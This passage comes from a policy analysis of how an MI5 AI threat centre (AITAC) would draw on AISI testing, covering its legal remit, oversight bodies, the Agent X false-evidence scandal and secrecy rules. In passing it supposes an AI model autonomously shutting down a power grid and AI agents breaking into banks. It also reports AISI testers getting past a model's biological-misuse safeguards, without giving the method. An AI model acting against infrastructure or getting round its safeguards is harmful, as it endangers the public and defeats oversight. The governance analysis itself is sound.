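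Misuse of AI by terrorists and hostile states clearly falls under the first function. An AI-assisted biological attack would also fall under it, even if the attacker had no political cause, because an epidemic would threaten national security.

MI5's remit also covers serious crime, but only in a supporting role. AITAC could assess AI-assisted fraud to help the NCA, but its legal basis would be weaker if it started advising banks on its own initiative. MI5 suspended its work on serious crime in 2006, when the NCA's predecessor opened, so the law has long allowed more of this work than MI5 has chosen to do.

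It is harder to argue that MI5's remit covers harm from an AI system that no person directs, because all the Act's examples of threats involve people. A lawyer for MI5 would point out that the words "in particular" leave room for other threats, and that a model that shut down the power grid by itself could do as much damage as a saboteur. One objection is that this reasoning would also cover floods, which nobody thinks MI5 should be responsible for. The argument would probably still succeed, because the Act does not define national security, and in the Rehman case in 2001 the House of Lords, then the highest court, left it largely to ministers to judge what national security requires.

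The economic function offers another legal basis. The Act refers to "actions or intentions", so the person abroad need not intend any harm, and a company normally counts as a person in British law. MI5 could therefore assess the danger from a Californian company whose AI agents broke into British banks by accident, but this function would not apply if a London company made the same mistake.

These limits matter most when MI5 wants to collect secret information. Its analysts need no special power to read a published AISI test, but MI5 would need a warrant to intercept an AI developer's messages. A minister and a senior judge would both have to accept that the warrant was necessary for national security or another purpose allowed by the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Necessity would be hard to show if AITAC suspected only a fault in training.

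### Who can check the centre

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee is the only outside watchdog whose ordinary work covers MI5's analysis as well as its surveillance. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, it can examine MI5's spending, administration and policy and, with restrictions, its operations. It can require MI5 to hand over papers, which would include AITAC's secret assessments, and only a minister can refuse. The Prime Minister can remove sensitive passages from the committee's reports before publication. After the London bombings, the committee reviewed JTAC's judgement, and it could do the same for one of AITAC's.

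The committee's access to AISI is less certain. An agreement with the Prime Minister lists the other parts of government that the committee oversees, and the original version dates from 2013, ten years before AISI existed. Unless ministers have since added AISI, the committee could read an AITAC paper but would have no right to see the AISI test records behind it. Other parliamentary committees can question AISI, but governments have generally not let the head of MI5 give evidence to them. The MPs who have studied AI most closely may therefore be unable to see what AISI's scientists do inside AITAC.

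The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, checks that public bodies use surveillance and other covert techniques lawfully. MI5 has to give his inspectors the documents they ask for. They could examine how MI5 obtained an intercepted message that AITAC relied on, but they would not normally assess whether AITAC drew the right conclusion from it. The Prime Minister can direct the Commissioner to look at other parts of MI5's work, which could include AITAC's analysis.

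The Investigatory Powers Tribunal is a court that hears complaints against the intelligence agencies. It can demand any document it needs, hold hearings in secret and award damages. In July 2026 it found that surveillance of a former BBC journalist over ten years had been unlawful, and MI5 and the Northern Ireland police had to pay him damages, according to The Irish Times' *MI5 and PSNI to pay damages to ex-BBC editor Vincent Kearney* (2026). The Tribunal can consider any conduct by MI5, including analysis, but only if someone affected by it complains, and few people would learn that a secret assessment had affected them. The judges would also rule on whether MI5 had acted lawfully, not on whether its assessment was correct.

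### The false evidence about Agent X

All three watchdogs depend on MI5 to tell them the truth, and in a recent case it did not. The case concerned Agent X, a neo-Nazi MI5 informant. A BBC investigation found that he had abused two former partners and had told one of them, known as Beth, about his work for MI5 in order to terrorise her, according to The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026). When the Attorney General went to the High Court in 2022 to stop the BBC from identifying him, an MI5 witness said the service had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informants are. In fact, an MI5 media officer had confirmed to a BBC journalist that X was an informant.

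MI5 also relied on the false account in a second High Court case and before the Tribunal, where Beth had brought a claim over her treatment. The Centre for Women's Justice, which represents her, explained in *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment on MI5's false evidence* that the false account led the Tribunal to wrongly decide it could hear MI5's defence in secret.

A draft report by the Commissioner's inspectors correctly contradicted MI5's evidence to the court, but the final version did not, the BBC reported in *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*. MI5 had seen the draft in February 2023 and "robustly asserted" that it had never departed from its policy, according to IPCO's *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office*. When Leveson later asked for documents to support this claim, MI5 gave him the same false assurance.

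In July 2025 the High Court called for an independent investigation. According to IPCO's *Agent X Investigation* (2026), Leveson's remit did not ordinarily cover what MI5 tells judges, and the investigation began after the Prime Minister directed it that September. Leveson's deputy, Sir John Goldring, led it and found "serious and systemic failures". The officer who spoke to the journalist had known the truth throughout and failed to report it, and others in MI5 knew too. MI5's file on X contained evidence that should have raised questions. Lawyers had not explained the duty of candour to the staff whose information went into witness statements. In *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), Leveson said that such failures "undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability".

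MI5 had apologised to Beth and paid her compensation earlier in 2026. On the day of the report, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026). By September the affair had led to resignations and disciplinary proceedings, as the Greek news site Enikos reported in *Σκάνδαλο στην MI5* (2026).

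On 3 November the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5, McCallum or any individual officer would not be in the public interest. It left the police free to pass evidence of a crime to prosecutors. McCallum had said in his 2025 speech the courts had "justly criticised" MI5. He now repeated his apology for its "serious failures". He has set up a programme of changes, which Leveson's inspectors will monitor.

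The legal commentator David Allen Green, writing in *Prospect*, called the ruling "remarkable and depressing". The judges had reasoned that a fine would take money from fighting terrorism, and Green replied in *Spies and judges* that courts fine water companies even though the money could go towards reducing pollution. He accepted that the court could not simply adopt Goldring's findings, some of which are disputed, but thought prosecutors were now unlikely to act because they must apply their own public interest test.

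The case is weak evidence about the quality of MI5's analysis. The false statement concerned MI5's own conduct, and staff made it while defending the service in court. The published findings do not suggest that JTAC or any other team of analysts was involved. A threat assessment is also a judgement about uncertain events, so it can be wrong even if everyone who worked on it was honest.

The case is better evidence about how MI5 responds to correction. Staff repeated a convenient account without checking it against the file, and the inspectors dropped a correct finding when MI5 objected. Both could happen with an assessment, particularly if the people checking it know less about AI than the people who wrote it. The truth came out because a journalist had taken part in the conversation and could contradict MI5. The nearest equivalent for AITAC would be an outside researcher who can repeat an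 AISI test, which is possible only if AISI publishes enough about it.

### What could happen to AISI's findings

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 does not apply to MI5, so the public has no right to information from it. If another public body holds information that came from MI5 or relates to it, that body can refuse to release it without considering whether the public would benefit. The same rules cover the NCA and GCHQ, which includes the NCSC. AISI, which publishes many of its test results, is therefore the only contributor to AITAC that has to answer freedom of information requests.

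Suppose a researcher makes a freedom of information request for the records of an AISI test that AITAC has used. The AITAC paper is clearly exempt. AISI's records of the test did not come from MI5, but officials could argue that they now relate to MI5 and are therefore exempt too. If the records did not relate to MI5, officials would usually have to rely on exemptions such as the one for commercial interests, and show that the case for secrecy outweighed the public interest in disclosure.

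The scientists would face restrictions too. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, members of MI5 commit a crime if they disclose without permission anything they learned there about security or intelligence, even if the disclosure does no harm. Ministers can extend this rule to people on loan, and it continues to apply after they leave. A scientist who returned to AISI from AITAC might have to ask MI5 before publishing work on a related subject.

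MI5 and AISI have not published any rules for handling shared findings. The table gives the likely treatment of each kind of finding, inferred from the law and from what AISI currently publishes.

| What AISI contributes | Likely treatment | What outsiders could not check |
|---|---|---|
| A routine test of a released model | AISI can still publish it | Very little, if AISI describes the conditions |
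| A test prompted by an MI5 case | Secret, because the choice of test could alert a suspect | Whether the test resembled the real case |
| A test of an unreleased model | Confidential at first, to protect the developer | Whether the developer fixed what AISI found |
| A way round a model's safeguards | Secret at least until the developer has fixed it | How much skill it takes |
| A scientist's opinion in an AITAC paper | Secret | Whether other scientists agree |

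Outsiders need to know a test's conditions as much as its result. AISI's December report on the two OpenAI models disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra access, so any reader could take the error into account. Only cleared officials would see such a warning in a secret paper, and few of them could judge how much it mattered.

Selective publication could also make the overall danger look smaller than it is, even if every published result is accurate. Suppose AISI runs 40 tests, ten of them reveal a serious danger, and eight of those ten are kept secret. The public would see serious dangers in two of 32 tests, or about 6%, when the true rate was 25%.

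AISI was never completely open, since its 2025 trends report did not name the models it had tested. AITAC would add to this lack of openness, though nobody has shown that AISI has published less since AITAC opened.

### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some of this material secret. If an assessment included a detail that only one member of a gang knew, publishing it could get an informant killed. This is why MI5 refuses to confirm or deny who its informants are. *MI5 Agent X and false evidence to the courts* (2026), by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, explains the official view that even confirming an operational method may damage national security. Criminals who learned which AI services MI5 could monitor would move to others.

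Developers would be less willing to let AISI test an unreleased model if rivals could read about it. Some findings would also be dangerous to publish, such as working instructions for getting past a model's safeguards against biological misuse.

Each of these reasons justifies withholding only part of an assessment. AISI can leave out the instructions and still report that its experts got past the safeguards in ten minutes, as it has done before. A developer's need for confidentiality mostly ends when it releases the model. Only protecting sources is likely to justify secrecy for decades, and that reason doesn't apply to a laboratory test that involved no informant.

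### What AITAC could publish

JTAC publishes the terrorism threat level and briefly explains any changes to it. JSTAT publishes no assessments. MI5 also publishes practical advice on its *News and Speeches* page, such as October 2024 guidance to help new technology companies protect themselves from hostile states. If AITAC follows these examples, the public will get warnings and advice without the analysis behind them.

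The NCSC is more open. It published the main judgements of its 2025 assessment of AI and cyber attacks, even though they drew partly on classified intelligence. AITAC could do the same and add confidence ratings.

The law would limit how far MI5 could go beyond this. The Director General must ensure that MI5 discloses information only when necessary for its functions, for preventing or detecting serious crime, or for criminal proceedings, as the European Court of Human Rights noted in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. A warning to water companies would easily qualify. Releasing test records so that academics could check them would be harder to justify, although MI5 could argue that outside checks improve its assessments.

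AISI is not subject to that restriction, so it is better placed to publish technical evidence. It could agree with MI5 to publish the methods, conditions and results of any test AITAC relies on, unless publication would expose a source or an investigation. If a test found a dangerous weakness, AISI would publish only after the developer had fixed it.
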